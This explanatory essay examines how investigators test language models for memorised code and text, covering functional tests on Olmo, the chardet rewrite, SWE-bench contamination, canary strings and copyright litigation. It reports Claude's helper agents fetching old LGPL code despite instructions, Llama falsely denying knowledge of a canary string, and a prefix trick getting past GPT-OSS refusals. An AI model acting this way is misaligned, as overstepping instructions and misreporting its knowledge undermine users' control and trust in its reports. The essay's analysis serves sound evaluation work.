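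Meeus and colleagues ran their main test on Olmo-3-32B, whose developers publish its training data and earlier versions. They compared a version saved before mid-training with one saved after it. From the mid-training data, they took functions of 10 to 50 lines and kept those with logic that an author might want to protect. They gave both versions each function's name, its inputs and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, but not the comment describing what the function does.

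A coding agent then made up ten inputs for each function, ran the original and the models' versions, and compared the results, including any error messages and changes to files:

functional match = inputs with identical results ÷ inputs tested

Meeus and colleagues treated a score of at least 0.8 as equivalent behaviour. They measured textual overlap with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of one to four tokens, and treated 0.75 or more as a near-copy.

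One function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version of Olmo wrote it with a completely different structure (a BLEU score of only 0.26), but its results matched the original's on 80% of inputs. The earlier version wrote unrelated logic and matched on none. Nobody could work out the values from the function's name, so the matching results are strong evidence that the later version had memorised them.

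Olmo-3-32B had functionally memorised 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the dataset and programming language. Text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the behaviour test had flagged. It also wrongly flagged others. About two-thirds of the functions it flagged did not behave like the originals, because the model had reproduced standard code or comments but not the logic.

On one set of Python functions, the later version produced near-copies of 1.6%, and the earlier version produced near-copies of 1.2%. Only 0.5% were functions that the later version alone reproduced. Someone who tested only the later version would have attributed about three times as much copying to mid-training as the comparison supports.

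The earlier version is an imperfect control. Mid-training also made Olmo a better programmer, so the later version may have worked out some functions without having memorised them. But some of the code had already appeared in pretraining, so the earlier version may have memorised it too, and the comparison would then understate memorisation.

When Olmo reproduced a function's behaviour but not its wording, the Python mid-training data contained, on average, 83 near-duplicates of that function in meaning but fewer than one in wording. Functions it did not reproduce had about 14 near-duplicates in meaning. Olmo had probably learned the logic from many programmers' versions, in which case it makes little sense to ask which file it copied.

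Running the code took two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues also asked language models to judge equivalence by reading the code. The best judge found 68% of the equivalent functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Only about 2% of the functions were equivalent, so in 10,000 functions the judge would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 98. An investigator would still need to run the flagged code.

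These results affect how an investigator should treat substitute code. Suppose a model says it doesn't have q_math.c memorised and offers "a similar implementation". It may not have memorised the text, but its substitute may still reproduce the logic. The original inverse square root routine trades accuracy for speed, with errors of up to about 0.2%. If the substitute produces exactly the same errors, it uses the same method, even if its variables have different names. A version that calls the standard square root function would not produce those errors.

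### The chardet rewrite

A dispute in March 2026 was about whether code that looks entirely different from the original can still be a copy. It concerned chardet, a widely used Python library that guesses a file's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released the first version in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. On 2 March 2026 Dan Blanchard, its maintainer since 2012, released version 7.0.0, a rewrite, under the permissive MIT licence, which he later replaced with the even looser 0BSD. The changelog credits the rewrite to "Dan Blanchard via Claude".

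*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports the initial exchange between Pilgrim and Blanchard. Pilgrim argued that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He said the claim that the new version was a complete rewrite was irrelevant, because its makers had had "ample exposure" to the original code. It was therefore not a clean-room rewrite, in which one team describes what a program does and another, which has never seen the code, writes a new one. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to produce independent work. He said he had started in an empty project with no access to the old source and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code.

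Blanchard later published the session records, which contradict part of this reply. Claude read several old files, some at Blanchard's request. On 27 February, helper agents started by Claude also fetched a file of about 567 lines from the old version, although Blanchard had not asked them to. Claude had already finished the part of the program that detects encodings, so this file can't have influenced that part's original design. Blanchard had also written most of the file himself. But the episode shows that telling an agent to avoid certain code does not guarantee that it will do so.

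The records also can't show what Claude learned in training. Blanchard accepts that the training data included chardet's source. He asked Claude to describe the old program from memory, without web searches or other tools, and checked the description against version 5.2.0. Claude knew the overall design well and could explain how the program checks bytes one at a time to rule out an encoding. But it left out several components, got a formula wrong, and invented the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE for states that the source identifies only by number.

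Blanchard concludes that Claude knew the architecture thoroughly but did not have a reliable copy of the code. The claim about the architecture is well supported, but the claim about the code needs a prefix test, because a model can describe a file badly and still continue it correctly.

Blanchard also compared the old and new code with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. The average similarity between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 was 0.04%, and the maximum was 1.30%. JPlag found three matches totalling 47 tokens. Two came from standard code for importing modules and reading command-line options, and the third paired a list of language codes with an unrelated list of settings.

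The maximum similarity is worth checking as well as the average. Versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 had an average similarity of 3.3%, because 6.0.0 added many new files, but a maximum of 80%, because the detection code had hardly changed. A high maximum can also be misleading, as when another tool found a 59% match between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 in a three-line file that starts the program and looks much the same in any Python package.

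The JPlag result is good evidence that Claude did not copy the old code, either verbatim or with the names changed, but it doesn't rule out subtler copying. As Corbet points out, a translation of chardet into Lisp would look very different, yet most people would consider it derived from the original. Blanchard's better argument is that the design changed. The old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each with its own running score, while the new one puts the file through a sequence of steps that eliminate candidate encodings.

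Matching behaviour would be weaker evidence of copying here than it was for the function with city values, because good detectors should all give the right answer. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence. If versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 misidentified the same odd files in the same way, and independent detectors did not, that would suggest copied logic, though similar training data could also explain some of the shared mistakes.

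Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to keep the old licence. As far as he knew, nobody had found copyrightable material from earlier versions in it, he said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). In *LLM based rewrites*, Tso (2026) considers a process in which one copy of a model describes the old program and another writes the new one. He notes that the second copy may have been trained on the original code, and that the result could be too similar whether or not the process counts as a clean room. He adds that people or models could also keep rewriting code until the resemblance disappears. A low similarity score would then be evidence only of thorough rewriting.

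If Blanchard had asked Claude whether it wrote the new program independently, a yes would have been almost no evidence that it had. A model keeps no record of which training documents influenced each line, and Claude might have repeated Blanchard's instruction as if it described what had happened. The session records are much better evidence of which files it opened. To measure the influence of training, researchers would need a version of Claude that had never seen chardet to use as a comparison, as Meeus and colleagues used the earlier version of Olmo.

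### Adafruit's 332 probes

Adafruit, an American electronics company, publishes open-source code for the parts it sells. Its managing director, Phillip Torrone, ran 332 probes to test whether open-weight models had memorised that code. AI Productivity's *Adafruit Tests Show LLMs Reproduce Open-Source Code Verbatim at High Rates* summarises the results.

GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused about 60% of requests to reproduce a file by name, mentioning copyrighted content. When Torrone supplied the first 40% of the same file and asked the model to continue, it complied every time. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, reproduced word for word 53% of stats.py, an example script for a small display.

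GPT-OSS's refusals were therefore poor evidence that it could not produce the code. Copyright was also a weak reason to refuse, since the code is open source. Unless the test setup added its own instructions, the refusals most likely came from training, because anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's output filter.

But Torrone's second request both avoided asking for a named file and supplied 40% of the text. The model may have complied because of the wording, or because the prefix made the rest easier to recall. An investigator could separate these explanations by supplying the same prefix in both requests, then asking the model to "reproduce the rest of this file" in one and "continue this code" in the other.

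AI Productivity does not report how many of the 332 probes used each kind of request, so it is hard to know how strong the evidence for "every time" is. If there were only ten requests to continue, a model that complies 74% of the time would still comply with all ten in about one test in 20. With 100 requests, a model would have to comply 97% of the time to have the same chance of complying with all of them.

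The 53% overlap also needs to be compared with the overlap for similar scripts written after the training cutoff. A model could get some lines right without having memorised the file, because a beginner's script for a display has to import certain libraries, set up the screen and draw text, and many programmers follow the same published example.

Torrone also found that models memorised code at 10 to 100 times the rate for text, with an overlap of about 0.15% for textbooks. The difference is probably real for popular example scripts, but it may not hold for code in general. People copy popular scripts into many projects, so these scripts can have far more copies online than a textbook. It would be fairer to compare an obscure script with an obscure textbook that has the same number of copies.

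### Recalling the answers to a benchmark

AI developers also need to know what code their models have memorised, because memorised solutions can inflate test scores. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems based on real reports of bugs and missing features in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's old code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The original fixes are public, so a model may have trained on them.

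OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for memorised benchmark material in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 knew each problem's true fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. It could change the other model's instructions or write the opening words of its reply. One model judged how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples the company published.

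OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. Gemini's example is the most convincing. GPT-5 gave it only the task ID "django__django-11099" and asked for the problem and the fix. Gemini correctly answered that a check on usernames wrongly allowed a line break at the end, and gave the right file, line numbers and both changed lines. Nothing in the ID suggests usernames. But 11099 also identifies the change in the public records of Django, a web framework, so Gemini may have learned the fix there rather than from a copy of the benchmark.

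The example from Claude Opus 4.5 does not necessarily show that the model had memorised the fix. Opus quoted a comment and the code below it word for word, which OpenAI presents as recall of the change. But the fix only deleted those lines, which had been in the public source of the astronomy library Astropy until then. Opus could therefore have memorised them without seeing the fix, and GPT-5's question had already described what the fix did.

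GPT-5.2 had to complete a problem description from a hint about a missing username. It supplied the two lines of code that the real fix added, but put them in the wrong place. The real fix looks for the username under another name and stops only if that fails. GPT-5.2's version stops without that check, so it would reject some valid logins. GPT-5.2 labelled its answer "approximate, from memory", which is more accurate than OpenAI's description of it as the exact fix. The two lines are also a fairly obvious response to the hint, so a good programmer might write them without having seen the fix.

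The benchmark's flaws provide another kind of evidence. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a model that uses this name has either guessed it or remembered it. OpenAI first suspected its own model of remembering solutions after GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. For one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the description did not explicitly require, which Django added in version 4.1. The reasoning dated the addition to "maybe" around version 4.1 or 4.2.

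OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 fixes each model could reproduce. Another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, provides a rough control. The same procedure found fewer and weaker signs of memorisation there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. If GPT-5 had simply been leaking the answers, it should have leaked them on SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI has since stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro as well, but because of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

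### Canary strings

One way to keep a benchmark out of training data is to put a canary string, a unique identifier, in every file so that developers can discard any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, introduced the idea in 2022.

Canary strings are also useful for testing disclaimers. The BIG-bench string has 32 hexadecimal digits, so the chance of guessing it is less than one in 10³⁶. A model can't produce it through skill or common idioms, as it might with a short piece of code. If the string is not in the prompt and the model has no web search, a correct answer must come from its weights.

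One user asked Llama 3.1 405B what a canary string was, and then whether it knew the one for BIG-bench. The model replied that it was familiar with the concept but "didn't have specific knowledge" of that string. When the user suggested that it might know the string and asked it to try, the model gave the correct one.

The disclaimer was therefore false, assuming the model couldn't search the web on the site used for the test. The user had already stopped using Meta's own chat site because the model searched the web there. The last message contained none of the digits, so it can't have supplied the answer, but it did ask the model to write the string instead of asking whether the model knew it. This single conversation is a clear example of a false disclaimer, though it doesn't show how often encouragement works.

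Encouraging a model to answer can also lead it to invent a string. GPT-4o mini, asked the same questions, gave 0xB3D4C0FFEE, which is far too short and ends with "coffee" spelled with a zero, an old programmers' joke. Only someone who can look up the real string can reliably tell an invented one from a memorised one.

The user had also written the benchmark's name as "BIG-BENCH", when its makers write "BIG-bench". Llama managed despite this mistake, but GPT-4o mini described a benchmark that does not exist. When the capitals were corrected, GPT-4o mini usually recognised the real benchmark but was still confused about what the string was for. The user made only about six attempts, and none of this shows that GPT-4o mini knew the string. Still, an investigator who gets a disclaimer should check the spelling and capitals of the name before drawing any conclusion.

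Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can also reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. Google chooses not to filter by canary string, which explains Gemini's result. A Google employee said the company instead looks for the benchmark questions themselves, which also catches copies that lack the string. The employee considered this the stronger method but would have used both. A critic who reported the Gemini result thinks Google's method is weaker, and also wants developers to use both. Opus's result is harder to explain, since Anthropic's public statements suggest that it does filter by canary string. A filter might miss a copy of the string with a line break in the middle, for example, but outsiders don't know what happened.

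A model can know the string without having trained on the benchmark. The string also appears in blog posts about AI testing, and several other benchmarks include it in their own canaries. Even if Google's filter worked perfectly, Gemini could have learned the string from those posts without seeing any BIG-bench questions. A model's knowledge of the string does show that the developer did not remove every document containing it.

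A model that doesn't reproduce the canary string may still have memorised the benchmark questions. Someone may have copied the questions to a forum without the string, so a developer could remove every document containing the string and still train on the questions. A model may also have memorised the string but fail to recall it. To find out whether a model has memorised the questions, an investigator has to test it on them.

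Programmers could put canary strings in their source files to help identify which copy a model learned from. But a string in a comment would often disappear when someone copied the code, and a model that reproduced only the logic would omit it. Meeus and colleagues propose functional canaries for a related purpose, detecting functional memorisation on a large scale. A functional canary could be an arbitrary value that changes the program's output in a rare case. It would survive if the variables were renamed and the code restructured, as most of the city values did in Olmo's version.

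## What a refusal, a disclaimer or a reproduction proves

An investigator who tests a model on q_math.c may get a dozen disclaimers, a few refusals and one stretch of matching code. To weigh these answers, the investigator has to estimate how often each would appear if the model had memorised the file and how often if it had not. An answer that is equally common in both cases is not evidence either way, even if the model words it confidently.

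### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares the two estimates:

likelihood ratio = P(answer | memorised) ÷ P(answer | not memorised)

A ratio above 1 makes memorisation more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. The investigator also needs a starting estimate, written as odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Then:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

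Suppose the investigator starts with a 50% probability that the model has memorised q_math.c, and assumes that it would disclaim knowledge of the file 30% of the time if it had memorised it and 60% of the time if it had not. Because 30% is half of 60%, a disclaimer halves the odds of memorisation from 1:1 to 1:2, and the probability falls to 33%.

The table does the same for other answers and other starting points. All the rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for this file.

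| Answer | If memorised | If not memorised | Ratio | From 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer of knowledge | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| Refusal citing copyright | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 11% | 51% | 91% |
| Long exact continuation | 40% | 0.01% | 4,000 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Failed continuation | 60% | 99.99% | 0.6 | 6% | 38% | 84% |

The disclaimer and the copyright refusal come from two different hypothetical models, because a single model could not refuse 90% of the time and disclaim knowledge another 30%. The last two rows are the two possible results of one test, in which the investigator gives the model a prefix from the middle of the file and checks whether at least 50 tokens of its output match the file.

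A match on that test is much more informative than a failure. A model that has not memorised the passage almost never continues it for 50 tokens, so a match is nearly conclusive evidence of memorisation. But in this example a model that has memorised the passage still fails 60% of the time, so failure is common whether or not the model has memorised it.

### How the assumptions change the result

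The starting estimate matters most when the ratio is close to 1. For a very large model that probably trained on many copies of q_math.c, an estimate of 90% might be reasonable, and the file is still probably memorised after a disclaimer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 10% might be reasonable, and the same disclaimer lowers it to 5%.

How strongly a successful continuation suggests that the model has seen the file depends on the test's false positive rate. The assumed rate of 0.01% suits a distinctive passage. If the suffix is a routine loop that adds up three coordinates, a model that has never seen the file might match it 10% of the time, and the likelihood ratio drops from 4,000 to 4. An investigator who was 50% confident before the test would then be only 80% confident. For the widely copied licence notice, the ratio is close to 1.

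How much a failed continuation proves depends on how often the test succeeds on memorised text. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before the test, that the model has memorised the target. If the test succeeds on memorised text 95% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, a failure lowers it to 49%. An investigator can estimate the success rate by running the test on text the model has certainly memorised, though such text is usually famous and therefore easier to recall than the target.

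Real measurements exist for a related question, whether a passage was in the training data. The Wikipedia tests that Cooper and colleagues ran on OLMo 2 32B imply that an exact ten-token match is about 4 times as likely if the model trained on the passage than if it didn't, and a 50-token match about 18 times as likely. Starting from 50%, a 50-token match raises the probability that the passage was in the training data to about 95%. The true probability is probably higher, because the one false positive may not have been a real one. A failure to match 50 tokens lowers the probability only from 50% to 49.8%, because the model failed on more than 99% of the passages it had trained on.

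### Why ten disclaimers are not ten pieces of evidence

Answers from one model usually aren't independent, so repeated disclaimers shouldn't be counted as separate evidence against memorisation. Ten independent disclaimers that each halved the odds would reduce a 50% chance of memorisation to about 0.1%. But if training has taught the model a stock reply to requests for long files, it will give that reply every time, and the tenth disclaimer will add no evidence to the first.

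In the extreme case, 30% of models that have memorised the file always disclaim it, as do 60% of those that have not. The ratio for ten disclaimers is then 0.5, the same as for one. Repetition helps measure how often the model gives an answer, which matters when comparing the target with a control text, but it can't rule out a cause that affects every attempt, such as a title that the model doesn't connect with the text.

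The investigator learns more from a different kind of test, such as asking the model to continue the text. If the model disclaims knowledge of the text but then produces a long exact continuation, the likelihood ratios for the two results multiply to 2,000. The probability that the model has memorised the text is then 99.95%, so the continuation easily outweighs the disclaimer. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the model has memorised the text.

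### "It refused, so it has the text"

Developers write rules for whole categories of text without checking which works a model has memorised, so they may forbid a model to recite something it couldn't recite anyway. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September 2026, states that the company's models are "trained to refuse" requests for verbatim copies of old news articles. That suggests OpenAI thought such copying was possible for some articles, but it isn't evidence that a model has memorised any particular one.

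A copyright refusal would be better evidence of memorisation if the model cited copyright only for texts it had memorised and disclaimed knowledge of the others. Suppose it cited copyright for 90% of memorised texts and 10% of the rest. A refusal would then raise the probability that a text was memorised from 50% to 90%. An investigator can test this by requesting novels published after the training cutoff. If the model cites copyright for those as often as for older novels, its refusals are uninformative.

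If the prompt contained none of the work's text, a block by an output filter is stronger evidence of memorisation than a refusal by the model, because the filter responds to text the model has already written.

### "It says it does not know the text, so it was not trained on it"

This inference goes from the disclaimer to "not memorised", and from there to "not in the training data". Both steps are weak, and the second would fail even if models' reports of what they had memorised were always accurate.

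Suppose there is a 90% chance that q_math.c was in the training data and a 50% chance that the model memorised it. That leaves a 40% chance that the model trained on the file without memorising it and a 10% chance that it did not train on the file. With the disclaimer rates assumed earlier, a disclaimer lowers the chance that the file was in the training data from 90% to 87%. Even if the model always disclaimed unmemorised files and never disclaimed memorised ones, a disclaimer would lower that chance only to 80%.

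A developer's records are therefore far better evidence of what a model trained on than anything the model writes. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, news publishers accused OpenAI in July 2026 of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their articles. If the tools work as the publishers describe, OpenAI could use them to check directly whether the data includes those articles.

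### "It reproduced the text, so that document was in the training data"

A long match is good evidence of memorisation only if the prompt didn't supply the text. Cooper and colleagues showed this by telling the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It copied both sets at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio was 1.

Less obvious prompts can have the same problem. One published method searches for a short, optimised prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. Cooper and colleagues used it to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also got a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

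Even when the text did come from the weights, the model may have learned it from a different document. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues from Google and Stanford tested this by deleting text from the training data and retraining. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model produced them for 151,598 documents.

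The researchers deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. The researchers searched the training data for a random selection of these completed sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. The deletion had missed copies with slightly different wording or punctuation, and the models had learned the text from those.

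They then used a stronger filter that deleted far more text, removing any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. The new models still completed about 1% of the target sequences. These completions were mostly patterns that a model can work out, such as counting in Roman numerals, whereas those that survived the weaker filter had included famous quotations. The researchers found no case of a model inventing a distinctive passage that happened to match a deleted one.

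In a second experiment, they added scrambled text instead of deleting anything. They chose three texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They produced up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing about half of the tokens with random ones, and fine-tuned models on them. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete one of the texts exactly, though no damaged copy contained a long run of the original. Splitting a text into small chunks worked much less well.

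Cooper and colleagues object to using these results to argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They count training on a near-duplicate as training on the text, so by their definition most of the "deleted" sequences were still in the data. The two groups mostly disagree about what "trained on" should mean. An investigator can conclude from these results that a long, distinctive match shows the training data contained the text or something very close to it, but not which document it came from.

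That limit matters for q_math.c, which has many modified versions, and even more for the file's licence notice. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment on OLMo-2-1B and reported that many of the sequences the model had memorised were software licence notices and other boilerplate.

The source of a text can also matter in court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, Judge William Alsup treated books that Anthropic had bought and scanned differently from those it had downloaded from pirate sites. If a model recited a chapter, the recitation would not show whether the model had learned it from a bought copy or a pirated one.

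### Missing outputs in California, song lyrics in Munich

American courts have so far decided little about recitation, partly because the authors who sued in the two leading cases lacked evidence of it. Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He assumed, as the authors contended, that the models retained compressed copies of their books. But he noted that the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and wrote that it would have been a different case if it had. Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, but the settlement does not cover what its models produce, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

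Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case thirteen authors brought over the Llama models. On the evidence before him, Llama did not produce more than about 50 words from any of their books, even when given prompts designed to draw out training data, and he concluded that this was too little to matter.

A finding like Chhabria's depends heavily on the tests behind it, and his does not show that Llama's weights held none of the thirteen authors' text. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised at least 31% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the thirteen. Their method also counts passages that no user could realistically extract, so the two findings may be compatible.

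GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of songs such as "Atemlos" and "Männer" almost exactly on request. According to heise's *Autocomplete*, OpenAI argued that its model only reflected parameters learned in training. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model must have memorised the lyrics and ordered OpenAI to stop storing them. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

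This factual inference is sound for the same reason that a long exact continuation is strong evidence in the table. The legal conclusion that memorised lyrics are a copy inside the model is more contested, and Lemley and Cooper note that the decision is under appeal.

### The dispute over prompting in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI called this a "rare bug" (Fortune, 2024) and later accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts to force the model to recite the articles. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court to make the *Times* hand over the prompts behind those examples, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

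By September 2026, both sides had run large studies. The figures below come from OpenAI's brief, so they are one side's account of the evidence.

| Study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's search of user chats | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions |
| OpenAI's prompts about random articles | 710 articles, over 68,000 outputs | None |
| OpenAI's adversarial prompts | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
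| Publishers' adversarial prompts | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles; under 4.4% of each on average |

OpenAI uses the 24 reproductions to argue that recitation is extremely rare. The count is a reasonable measure of what users receive, but it doesn't show well how much the model has memorised, because most ChatGPT users never ask for an old news article. If one conversation in 100,000 contained such a request, the sample would contain 200 of them, and 24 reproductions would be a 12% success rate. If one in 100 did, the rate would be 0.012%.

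Safeguards also lower the count. OpenAI trains its models to refuse these requests and has added a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs from before that filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs should be better evidence of what the models could reproduce.

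The second study is weaker evidence than its 68,000 outputs suggest, because they cover only 710 articles and outputs about the same article are not independent tests. If such prompts could extract 0.4% of all the articles, a random sample of 710 would still contain none of the extractable ones about 6% of the time. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, and 0.4% of those would be about 43,000.

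In the publishers' own results, fewer than 2.6% of the articles is a small share, but 2.6% of a million articles is 26,000. According to Qubit's *Nyilvánosságra került, hogy egy Microsoft-vezető szerint az AI-modellek lopásra épülnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the publishers' unsealed brief, OpenAI staff expected in 2022 that GPT-4 would memorise a lot of data and be surprisingly good at reciting text.

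The argument about "manipulated" prompts confuses what ordinary users receive with what the weights contain. A study of what users receive needs realistic prompts, and OpenAI is right that 250 million adversarial ones are not realistic. But adversarial prompts are a legitimate way to test what the weights contain, as long as they don't supply the answer. The publishers could check that they don't by using articles published after the training cutoff as controls.

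No court has settled the dispute. The publishers' request for a ruling without trial covers only training, so even a decision in their favour might leave the question of recitation open (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled by 2 November, when Rijo described the case in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). According to *OpenAI遭控竊新聞內容訓練AI 紐時批明知故犯*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 that cites the news agency AFP, a decision is not expected before 2027.

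In the most recent related ruling, on 4 December 2026, a federal appeals court revived a suit against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet. The suit is about whether OpenAI removed titles, authors' names and other copyright information from articles before training, according to TheWrap's *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. The ruling does not decide what a recitation or a refusal proves.

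### Probabilistic copies

American law defines a copy as a physical object in which a work is fixed stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. A file of model weights is stable, but Lemley and Cooper ask whether a book is fixed in the weights if the model produces it only some of the time.

For Llama 3.1 70B, they think the answer is probably yes for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which the model reliably reproduces, and no for *Sandman Slim*, which they could not extract.

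A harder, intermediate case is a passage that appears once in 1,000 attempts, while the other 999 outputs are new text. Nobody would claim that the model had stored those 999 in advance, since it could generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper argue that the law should probably treat the one matching output the same way. On their view, the model contains ingredients for the passage, and the copy is created when the model writes it. They compare this with Microsoft Word, which contains everything needed to type *Hamlet* but does not contain *Hamlet*.

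They also give the best objection to their own argument. The matching passage may have a one in 1,000 chance of being generated while each of the other outputs has a one in 100 million chance, whereas Word is no more likely to produce *Hamlet* than any other text. A deterministic method such as beam search may also return the passage every time, even though random sampling rarely does. Whether the same weights contain a copy could then depend on which decoding method a court considered, which seems an odd way to decide what a file contains.

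The US Copyright Office takes the broader view that anything in the weights is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper point out that it cites no cases for this. Lemley previously represented the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though as of July 2026 he was not working for any clients.

If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, making the weights could infringe copyright even if no user ever sees the text, and a copy of one substantial passage may be enough to infringe. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model would be making another copy. Courts can also order infringing copies destroyed, and Lemley and Cooper doubt that developers can reliably remove a single work from a finished model.

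### Whether guardrails matter if the weights hold the work

A company with good refusals and filters can argue that a copy nobody can reach is too trivial to count as infringement. American courts ignore trivial copying, and they consider how visible the copied work is when deciding what is trivial. For instance, a film may show a copyrighted object briefly in the background without infringing. Lemley and Cooper think courts could extend this reasoning to text that guardrails keep from users, though no court has yet done so. The company could also argue fair use, since a copy that never reaches a reader does little to replace the original and mainly helps the model write other things.

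Copyright owners can reply that the law forbids making a copy, whether or not anyone looks at it. Courts have awarded damages for copies of software that nobody used. The argument that copying was trivial also usually fails, according to a study that Lemley and Cooper cite. Guardrails can fail too, as they did when Ahmed and colleagues extracted book text from all four commercial systems they tested. And someone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's filter and train away its refusals.

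Adding a filter doesn't change the weights, so the owners have the better argument on whether a copy exists. The companies have the better argument on how much harm the copy does, at least when they keep the weights private and their guardrails work. A refusal to recite q_math.c would therefore be some evidence that a company's guardrails work, but it would not help a court decide whether the file is in the weights.
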